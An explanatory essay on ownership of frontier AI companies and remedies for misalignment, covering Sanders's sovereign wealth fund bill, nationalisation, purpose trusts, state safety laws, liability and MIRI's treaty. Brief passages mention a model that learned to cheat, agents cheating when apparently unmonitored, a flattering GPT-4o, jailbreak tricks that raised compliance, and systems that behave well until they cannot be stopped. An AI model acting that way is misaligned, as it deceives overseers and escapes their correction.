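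The prospectus warns investors that the company may make decisions that reduce the value of their shares. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic arguably passed one such test when it kept its two limits on military use and lost business with the Pentagon, but its employees' shares did not yet have a public price that could fall suddenly.

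KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that after most of the founders are gone and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve overlapping three-year terms. Overlapping terms slow a hostile takeover, but they don't guarantee that the next directors will share the founders' priorities.

Charters like these can reduce the pressure for a quick profit, mostly by taking votes away from investors, but the companies still need money. The charters also bind only the companies that adopt them, and Fried and Reiter expect less scrupulous rivals to take any profitable opportunity a careful company gives up. Chiang made the same argument about AI that refuses to do harm.

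### Half the shares for the public

Sanders's plan, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced on 18 June 2026, would apply to all the large AI companies at once. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state holds on behalf of its people, such as the one Norway built from its oil revenue. In a New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that AI companies had trained their models on humanity's collective knowledge and should share the wealth with the people who produced it.

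The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time 50 per cent tax that companies would pay in shares instead of cash. It would cover firms with at least $200 million in annual sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, and new firms would owe it when they reached that size. Companies that also did other business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, so that the public would get half of the AI business and none of the rest.

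A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. One seat would go to a labour representative and another to an AI safety expert. The commission would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the fund's own solvency, and could use its votes to block companies' decisions.

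*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that the fund would pay each American more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic works if the fund is worth $7 trillion, since five per cent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million residents.

The best-known AI laboratories would supply only a small part of the $1,000. If Anthropic is valued at $1.75 trillion, half of it would be worth $875 billion, or about $2,600 per resident. Paying out 3 per cent a year would give each person about $77, and Sanders's 5 per cent would give $129. Half of OpenAI, at its March valuation of $852 billion, would add another $63 at 5 per cent. Most of the money would have to come from the companies that build data centres and computing equipment, and from the AI businesses of the technology giants. The payment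 would also depend on share prices, which change every day.

An extra $1,000 a year would help people during mass unemployment, but nobody could live on it. Sanders expects the payments to grow with the companies, and half the shares would be worth a great deal in the extreme case that Trammell and Patel describe, in which owners receive nearly all income. The fund is therefore more useful as insurance against that case than as a replacement for wages now.

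Paying people could also reduce the fund's power. AI companies that spend everything on growth may pay their shareholders nothing. The fund would then have to sell shares to raise cash. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 to about 30 per cent after ten years, and it would lose votes at the same rate.

The votes might do more than the money to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Sanders said the public "must have the ability to slow it down", and a single shareholder with half the votes in every large American laboratory would be well placed to do so. A board that delays a model alone may lose customers to a rival, but the commission could ask for the same delay at all these laboratories. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the AI race, teams take fewer risks when they care less about which of them wins.

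The commission would have its own reasons to hesitate over a delay, though. If a delay reduced the fund's value by 10 per cent, everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $100, and people would complain to politicians. Voters as well as investors would then have a profit motive. Theirs would be weaker than that of a founder with billions of dollars in shares, but many more people would have it.

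Special voting shares are another obstacle. If the tax took half of Anthropic's ordinary shares but none of the special ones, the fund would own half the company but have only about 25 per cent of the votes on general matters. The summary specifies shares in exact proportion to those outstanding, perhaps to prevent this, but it's not obvious how the tax could take half of the founders' single share.

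### Objections to a public stake

*No One Can Control the Future*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, rejects the premise that the public is owed anything. It argues that everyone builds on earlier inventions, and that influencing a product does not give someone a right to own it. That is a reasonable objection to Sanders's claim that the companies stole their material, and whether they did is partly a matter for copyright law. Another gap in his argument is that the payments would go only to Americans, although the text came from people all over the world. But governments tax companies without claiming to have made their products, so Sanders could drop the argument about collective knowledge and defend the fund as a way to share an unusually large gain.

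Reason also warns that politicians will protect companies the state partly owns. It gives the example of Facebook, which many people thought too powerful to fail before the share of American teenagers using it fell from 71 per cent in 2014–15 to 32 per cent in 2022. A government that had turned Facebook into a public utility might have kept it dominant for longer. Sanders's fund would at least receive half of any successful newcomer too, but only once the newcomer reached $200 million in sales. Until then, it would be taking customers from companies the public partly owned and giving the public nothing in return.

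If the state might take half of a company, people could be less willing to invest in it. Suppose a start-up needs $100 million and has a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $1.5 billion, and otherwise fails. An investor can expect $150 million on average and will probably take the risk. If the state takes half of the company when it succeeds, the average falls to $75 million, and she will keep her money. The effect on existing companies would be smaller, because their investors have already paid and the tax is supposed to happen only once. But investors would have to believe it won't be repeated, and one Congress can't bind later ones. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might consider lower investment an advantage.

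Another objection is that the government already has too many roles. In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, who points out that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them. It could hardly stay neutral if it owned them too, since a fine or successful lawsuit against them would reduce everyone's payment.

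Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, shares this concern but still sees a case for a small stake. He would put it in a separate fund, outside the control of the ministries that regulate or use AI. The fund would have few or no votes, and the companies it invests in would still be subject to competition law and liable for harm. Independent regulators would set the same safety rules for all companies. Kalash also wants to prevent the state from dictating a model's output or using the model for surveillance.

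These safeguards would work largely because the fund couldn't interfere, but that would also prevent it from delaying an unsafe model or stopping a company from making its chatbot more flattering. Kalash leaves such decisions to the law, so the public stake would add income but no protection. Sanders wants the stake to provide both, so he has to accept the risk that a president will influence the commission. Giving its members long terms and making them hard to dismiss would reduce that risk, though the president would still choose the nominees.

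OpenAI has moved towards the passive version. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes reports from July that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $42.6 billion. That is about $125 per resident, or about $6 each a year if the stake paid out 5 per cent annually. In June, Donald Trump had said that he wanted to discuss such stakes with AI companies and create "almost a partnership with the American public".

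Techdirt sees this as a president demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. Kalash thinks a small stake could be cheaper for a company than strict regulation or a forced break-up, so he insists that the company must get no favours in return. The sums support the suspicion, because a payment of $6 a year would hardly change anyone's life, but a government that held $42.6 billion of OpenAI's shares might hesitate to do anything that would lower their price.

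Sanders often notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed, in general terms, public funds that would hold stakes in AI. Those proposals would share the income from AI with the public, while his bill would also share the power to block decisions.

### Nationalisation

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the state should take over AI companies completely. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few very rich people. He cites a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would have regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Ackerman unfairly treats this as permission to kill up to 50 people. A threshold for blocking a release in advance does not make smaller disasters legal.

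His complaint about secrecy is stronger. Anthropic's own researchers say AI might kill everyone, and outsiders can't tell whether this is an honest warning or a way to raise the value of the companies' shares. A government that owned the laboratories could find out. It could also stop development, and no investor could sue over the lost profits. Inspectors with a legal right to enter would learn much of this without the government owning the laboratories, but they would depend more on what the companies chose to show them.

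Nationalisation would be expensive because the American constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. At the prices above, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would cost about $2.6 trillion, or some $7,700 per resident. Workers Power proposes paying nothing, which would require changing the constitution. The government would also have to cover the companies' running costs. Outlook Business reports that OpenAI expected to spend $25 billion more than it took in during 2026 and didn't expect positive cash flow until 2029. Congress might provide less money than investors have, which would slow the work, or it might provide more if it thought the country was in an arms race.

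The R Street Institute, a research organisation that favours free markets, fears that government ownership of AI could reduce invention as well as lose money. In its paper *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that people discover which ideas work through competition. Officials who owned the industry would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and would often choose badly. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

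He is probably right about discovery for most products, since users leave a bad chatbot for a better one. The argument is weaker for a system that could escape human control, because a company can't learn from a failure that nobody survives. Broad taxes could also replace the income from a public stake, although a tax on profits raises nothing from a company that makes a loss, even if its shares are already valuable because investors expect profits.

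The most serious objection to full nationalisation is that a state owning every leading model could use them to watch its critics or decide what people read. The Pentagon has already tried to remove Anthropic's limit on the surveillance of Americans. Supporters of nationalisation can reply that private ownership doesn't prevent this, as a government can usually find some company willing to sell it the software. But if several companies own the models, at least one can refuse.

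Alex Williams, whose book *Inventing the Future* called for full automation, told Kayser-Bril in *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI* that people would have to control AI, presumably through the state or an international institution, before the left could use it for that purpose. Kayser-Bril observes that European states controlled radio and television from the 1920s until the late 1980s. This history offers some reassurance, but state broadcasters produced news that embarrassed ministers in some countries and propaganda in others, depending mostly on whether the law protected journalists. A democracy that nationalised AI would need similar protection for its engineers before the government had reason to overrule them.

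Thierer also worries that if state ownership slowed American laboratories, a foreign rival might overtake them. Sanders's bill is meant to stop companies from escaping his tax by moving their headquarters, but it can't tax a foreign laboratory or stop a researcher from joining one. Sanders might answer that governments, unlike companies, can negotiate limits with each other, as they did on missiles, though this would work only if the rival were willing.

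Even without these problems, a nationalised company would keep its old owners' design choices, as Morozov pointed out, and public owners elsewhere have mixed safety records. Nationalisation would most clearly remove the private gain from cutting corners, but it would be a poor remedy for harms that the state itself wants to inflict.

### Workers' control and purpose trusts

Workers' control appeals to socialists who distrust the state, but OpenAI's 2023 crisis is an awkward precedent for it. Nearly all the employees together overruled the board, which few workforces have ever done. They used this power to bring back the chief executive, whom directors had dismissed partly over safety. Many employees owned shares that would have lost most of their value if the company had collapsed.

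A workers' cooperative would strengthen such interests. OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion at the time, so if its 770 employees had owned it equally, each would have had over $100 million. They would have owned a machine that replaces other people's labour. A call-centre worker who lost her job to it would have had no vote and no share of the profits.

Workers Power avoids this by including workers and users from outside the companies. A council that represented call-centre staff might well insist on slower automation or better compensation. But the engineers, the people whose jobs were at risk and the hundreds of millions of users have conflicting interests, and the council would still have to decide how many votes to give each group. The engineers would also know far more than anyone else about whether a model was safe. If the other members had to rely on their word, the engineers would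 have more influence even if every group had equal votes.

In Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), the economist Peter Dorman starts from the idea that people want different things. He wants to take AI away from wealthy investors to spread the wealth, weaken the pursuit of profit, and bring regulation inside the companies. He favors internal regulation because he thinks outsiders will never keep up with how models are trained. He would still pass some general laws at once, beginning with a ban on chatbots that call themselves "I".

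Dorman thinks Sanders's plan would help share the wealth and could force companies to publish more information. But he objects that government control is often far from democratic control. People vote only every few years, and their wishes have lost most of their influence by the time they reach the officials who make the decisions. A single public owner would also have to choose between aims that citizens disagree about.

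His alternative is to put AI companies under purpose trusts. A purpose trust exists to carry out a stated aim, rather than to benefit particular people as most trusts do, and its trustees must use its property for that aim. One trust might develop AI for hospitals and another might build tools that protect users' privacy. If the hospital trust's software made money, the trustees could spend it on better software or cheaper care. The trust would have no shareholders to claim the money, and a minister could not order it to spy on patients except through a law that applied to everyone.

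Patagonia shows that such an arrangement can work for an ordinary company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is also a purpose trust, but it shares power with founders and depends on outside investors. Dorman's version would remove the investors, which again raises the question of who would pay for the chips. A trust could make small, specialised models with modest grants. To compete with the largest laboratories, it would need either public money, which would give the state influence, or profits from its products, which would give the trustees a reason to pursue sales.

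Fried and Reiter's criticism applies here too, since trustees who answer to nobody can neglect their purpose or interpret it strangely. Courts could enforce the terms of the trust, and its founders could let patients or staff elect some of the trustees. Having many trusts limits the damage any one of them can do. But no single owner could then slow them all down, and two trusts that both hoped to cure cancer first might race each other as companies do. Purpose trusts therefore suit people who fear concentrated power more than they fear a race.

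### What has become law

None of the plans to transfer ownership of the AI laboratories had become law by early December 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Even a Congress that supported the bill would need the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. OpenAI's 5 per cent stake remains a proposal, and Ackerman, Workers Power and Dorman advocate changes that have not yet been put to a vote.

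The charters, by contrast, are already in force under existing company law. Delaware has recognised public benefit corporations since 2013, and OpenAI and Anthropic both use that form.

Governments have also begun to acquire shares in the wider industry without passing a general law about AI. The Trump administration converted grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of roughly 10 per cent. India's government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, which has received public support. Trump signed an order in February 2025 calling for an American sovereign wealth fund, but DeHaven said in 2026 that no formal fund existed and that a president could not create one by order. For now, the US government can become a shareholder in a technology company through a deal with the company's managers, and no commission exists to decide how to vote the shares.

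## Remedies for misalignment and how they compare

Safety rules for AI have got further than plans to change who owns it. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws regulating the most powerful models since September 2025. People who see misalignment as the main danger also want more research on how to train and understand models, and many want companies to pay for the damage their systems do. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that would stop the most advanced development altogether. None of these measures would change who owns AI companies, though the treaty could make those companies worth far less.

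### Research on training and understanding models

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39 per cent, dealt with human feedback. In the usual method, a model writes two answers to a question and a person picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and developers train the first to write answers that the second scores highly. This works less well when the people judging a model's answers can't follow them. In one proposed solution, called debate, two copies of an AI criticise each other's arguments and a person decides which is right.

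Another 24 per cent of the papers were about interpretability, the attempt to translate a model's weights into ideas people can understand. If it worked well enough, engineers could look for a harmful plan directly instead of waiting for the model to act on it.

Even with success in both areas, Mark's recommender would keep running, and companies could go on replacing workers and paying little for data labelling. They would also have a more reliable product to sell, so this remedy mostly serves the owners' interests. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that people in power could misuse alignment methods for censorship. A technique that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb could also stop it from mentioning a massacre. The paper still opposes halting the research, partly because of reported cases of badly aligned chatbots driving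 people to suicide.

### Whether alignment research is product development

Jessica Dai argues in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". She compares human feedback to the focus groups that companies have long used to design and market products. In her view, this feedback teaches a chatbot to sound good, which customers like, without changing the abilities that made people fear a catastrophe. She doesn't want the companies to stop, and she accepts that they might both build good products and prevent disasters.

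The history of ChatGPT supports her. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, recounts how the company's alignment staff trained language models with human feedback. People preferred the answers of one such model to those of a model more than a hundred times larger. Several researchers worked on a version that could browse the web, partly because looking things up might make a model more honest. According to the essay, ChatGPT inherited much of that project's code, and its launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, thinks ordinary training on good conversations would have had much the same effect. The essay rejects this, citing how much people preferred the smaller model.

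But work that helps sales can also make a product safer, as better brakes do for a car. *Positive Alignment* (2026) reports that models have gone from refusing almost no harmful requests to refusing more than 97 per cent, and credits safety work with helping AI to spread. The refusal figure somewhat overstates how safe the models are, since tricks got several of those in the Swiss comparison to comply far more often.

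A better test is whether companies do safety research that isn't profitable. Delaney and colleagues found only one paper on building deliberately misaligned models to study them, and none on how groups of AI systems might go wrong together. They didn't expect companies' incentives to do either kind of research to grow much. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice.

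The universities' figure was just 6 per cent, which suggests that profit alone doesn't explain the neglect. The profit motive may still contribute, because companies keep their records of how people use their models private, which prevents outsiders from studying them. Since Delaney and colleagues' survey, Anthropic has published the kind of work they thought companies would neglect, including its study of the model that learned to cheat. Such candour may benefit a company that markets itself as careful, but the results didn't make its models look good.

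Some alignment researchers share Dai's complaint. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* says that only a tiny fraction of the field studies methods that would still work on AI far more capable than people, and partly blames funding incentives. Delaney and colleagues propose that governments, philanthropists and universities pay for the work that companies leave undone. That would help whoever owned the companies, since a cooperative that sells a chatbot might neglect the same subjects.

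### Independent testing and liability

Customers can't easily check whether a model is aligned. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives because of the company's claims about its training method, which nobody had independently evaluated.

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 18 hours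 of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims.

Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require yearly outside audits of the largest developers. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Even a careful company would want its rivals under the same rules, so the endorsement doesn't prove the law is weak. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that California's latest recommendations include safety standards, continuing oversight and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

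These laws don't address most of the ownership critics' complaints. An auditor can pass a model that puts thousands of people out of work, because the audit covers catastrophic risk, not wages. The size threshold also excludes Ted's screener and the Dutch benefits model, which needed a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations. The cost to owners is modest, and a clean audit may reassure customers.

Liability could cost them much more. Suppose a company can earn £10 million by releasing a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing £2 billion of damage. The expected damage is £20 million, so a company liable for all of it would not release the model. But a company with only £500 million in assets could lose no more than that, so its expected cost would be £5 million and it would release the model. Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap. Liability is a poor remedy for human extinction,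 the danger MIRI fears most, because nobody could make a company pay afterwards.

Lawsuits can address some harms that better alignment would not. Strauss and colleagues describe suits accusing Character.ai of designing its chatbots to be addictive, and nearly 30 suits over copyright. A court can order a chatbot's operator to pay damages even if the chatbot works as intended. But dismissing workers is usually legal, so workers who lose their jobs usually can't recover their losses by suing.

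Testing and liability can also weaken each other. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that under laws signed in September 2026, a voluntary audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm. This arrangement benefits the public if the auditors find the faults, but if they don't, the company gains some protection from lawsuits without making its model much safer.

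### The treaty

Testing can't protect people from a system clever enough to behave well until it can't be stopped, so Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent anyone from building one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft agreement that the United States and China would sign first and other countries could join later.

The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model that took more than 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵, and the American state laws begin at 10²⁶. The ban would also apply to public laboratories. The larger version of Switzerland's Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so this model took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six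 times the limit.

Software is hard to monitor, so inspectors would watch the chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient chips and training methods, because such advances would let people build dangerous systems with less computing power. Countries could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, a limited cyber or military attack.

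*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, proposes a council of 15 countries that would settle most questions by majority vote. In MIRI's version, the United States and China would have to agree on everything. That may be easier to negotiate, but it would give two governments enormous power over a technology that affects everyone. MIRI expects the two countries to start with a smaller commitment, such as a promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, and to test ways of checking each other's compliance before accepting limits.

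The treaty threatens owners more than any other alignment remedy. Investors value AI companies highly because they expect much better models, which the treaty would forbid. But it might also protect the companies that are already ahead. MIRI's limits apply to training and research, so if governments let companies keep running their existing models, no newcomer could legally train a rival of the same size. The companies that own today's best models would then have a lasting advantage, and a public stake in those companies would become more useful.

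The treaty would also leave present harms largely as they are. It explicitly allows industrial automation, so companies could keep replacing workers with the AI they have. It would probably slow the growth of data centres, and it would delay the full automation that Trammell and Patel describe.

### Better testing or a better owner

A simple model shows when each kind of remedy does more good. Suppose a new AI system has a dangerous flaw with probability f. Testing misses the flaw with probability m. If testing finds it, the owner releases the system anyway with probability r. The chance of a harmful release is then

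f(m + (1 − m)r)

The numbers in the table are invented, with f at 0.2 throughout.

| | Testing misses the flaw (m) | Owner releases it anyway (r) | Chance of a harmful release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| An owner who never releases a known flaw | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Perfect testing | 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

A perfectly careful owner reduces the risk to f × m, and perfect testing reduces it to f × r. The better single remedy is therefore testing when m is larger than r, and a careful owner when r is larger. The same rule holds for partial improvements. Halving m in the example reduces the risk to 0.11, while halving r reduces it to 0.12. But if testing missed 20 per cent of flaws and the owner ignored 70 per cent of the warnings, perfect testing would reduce the risk from about 0.15 to 0.14, while a perfectly careful owner would reduce it to 0.04.

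Nobody has measured m or r for a real laboratory. When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o, it lacked a relevant test and also overruled doubts about the model. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, m is close to 1, and the risk is close to f no matter how responsible the owner is.

In the model, a change of owner affects only r, which is probably wrong. An owner without close rivals might allow more time for testing. If that cut m to 0.3 and r to 0, the risk would be 0.06, lower than with perfect testing under the old owner. A badly funded public laboratory might have an m of 0.7 and an r of 0.1, for a risk of about 0.15, slightly higher than at the start. Ownership could also change f, since an owner in less of a hurry might train the system more carefully, or might have less reason to invent a safer method. Testing can also affect r, because an owner may hesitate to ignore a warning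 that an outside auditor has seen too.

The model also treats every flaw as equally harmful and covers only one release. If ten laboratories each made one release with an independent 0.14 risk of harm, the chance of at least one harmful release would be about 78 per cent. A treaty would work by reducing the number of releases. For an ownership critic, the model's biggest omission is harm from systems that have no flaw, such as Mark's recommender, which would count as perfectly safe.

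### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks to humanity, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Days later, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They criticised the letter for steering the debate towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignoring the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power. They blamed the race to build larger models on decisions "driven by the profit motive".

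Gebru's later paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the pursuit of AGI to ideologies with roots in eugenics. Smart and colleagues cite it when they argue that treating misaligned AI as a threat to human survival helps developers evade accountability. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, argue that the risk of extinction doesn't threaten anyone's business model, because either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. This is a fair point about companies that talk about extinction while carrying on as before, but not about MIRI.

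*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction charge into steps and questions whether each one causes the next. For example, talk of extinction may not have increased investment in AI, since ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the fear.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test how these narratives affect public opinion. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter.

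The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people still considered more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, which fits the distraction charge. But that result was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

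This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't push other worries out of people's minds, at least not immediately. But five headlines are very different from years of news coverage, and the participants weren't deciding which research to fund or which bills to debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

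Müller and Spielkamp note that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. That is a lot of money for a small field, but it came at the expense of research on present harms only if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded that research. The funder grew out of a charity evaluator and might have spent the money on malaria instead. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the two camps disagree about whether alignment is better funded.

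Lawmakers' time is harder to expand than a research budget. Müller and Spielkamp note that Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of influence, but they don't identify a bill on present harms that failed because of it. The American state laws support the charge better, since legislators spent their effort on rules that apply to a handful of very large models. This isn't inevitable, since the European Union's AI Act regulates risky uses such as hiring software, whatever the model's size, and also puts extra duties on the largest general-purpose models.

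### What both camps support

Gebru and her colleagues agreed with parts of the letter they criticised, including its call for watermarks to help people recognise AI-generated media. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to answer for what their products do. Bristow and colleagues find that both camps distrust the companies, worry about competitive pressure and often support the same regulations.

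Strauss and colleagues, for example, want companies to let outside researchers study records of how their systems behave in real use. Those records could reveal a chatbot that makes lonely people dependent on it, or an agent that cheats when its actions appear to be unmonitored. Whistleblower protection, another example, is in all three American state laws and MIRI's draft agreement. Workers can use it to report that their employer has hidden a dangerous test result, whether the employer did so to protect its share price or out of fear of falling behind a rival.

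The two camps have also worked together on legislation. In 2024 the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, which warns about extinction, sponsored a California bill with a group that campaigns for a guaranteed income and against concentrated corporate power. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported it. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes and created CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but the law he signed a year later included a plan for CalCompute as well as safety rules. Universities and small companies could use the cluster to test models or build their own without depending on the largest AI companies, though the state would still have to fund its construction.
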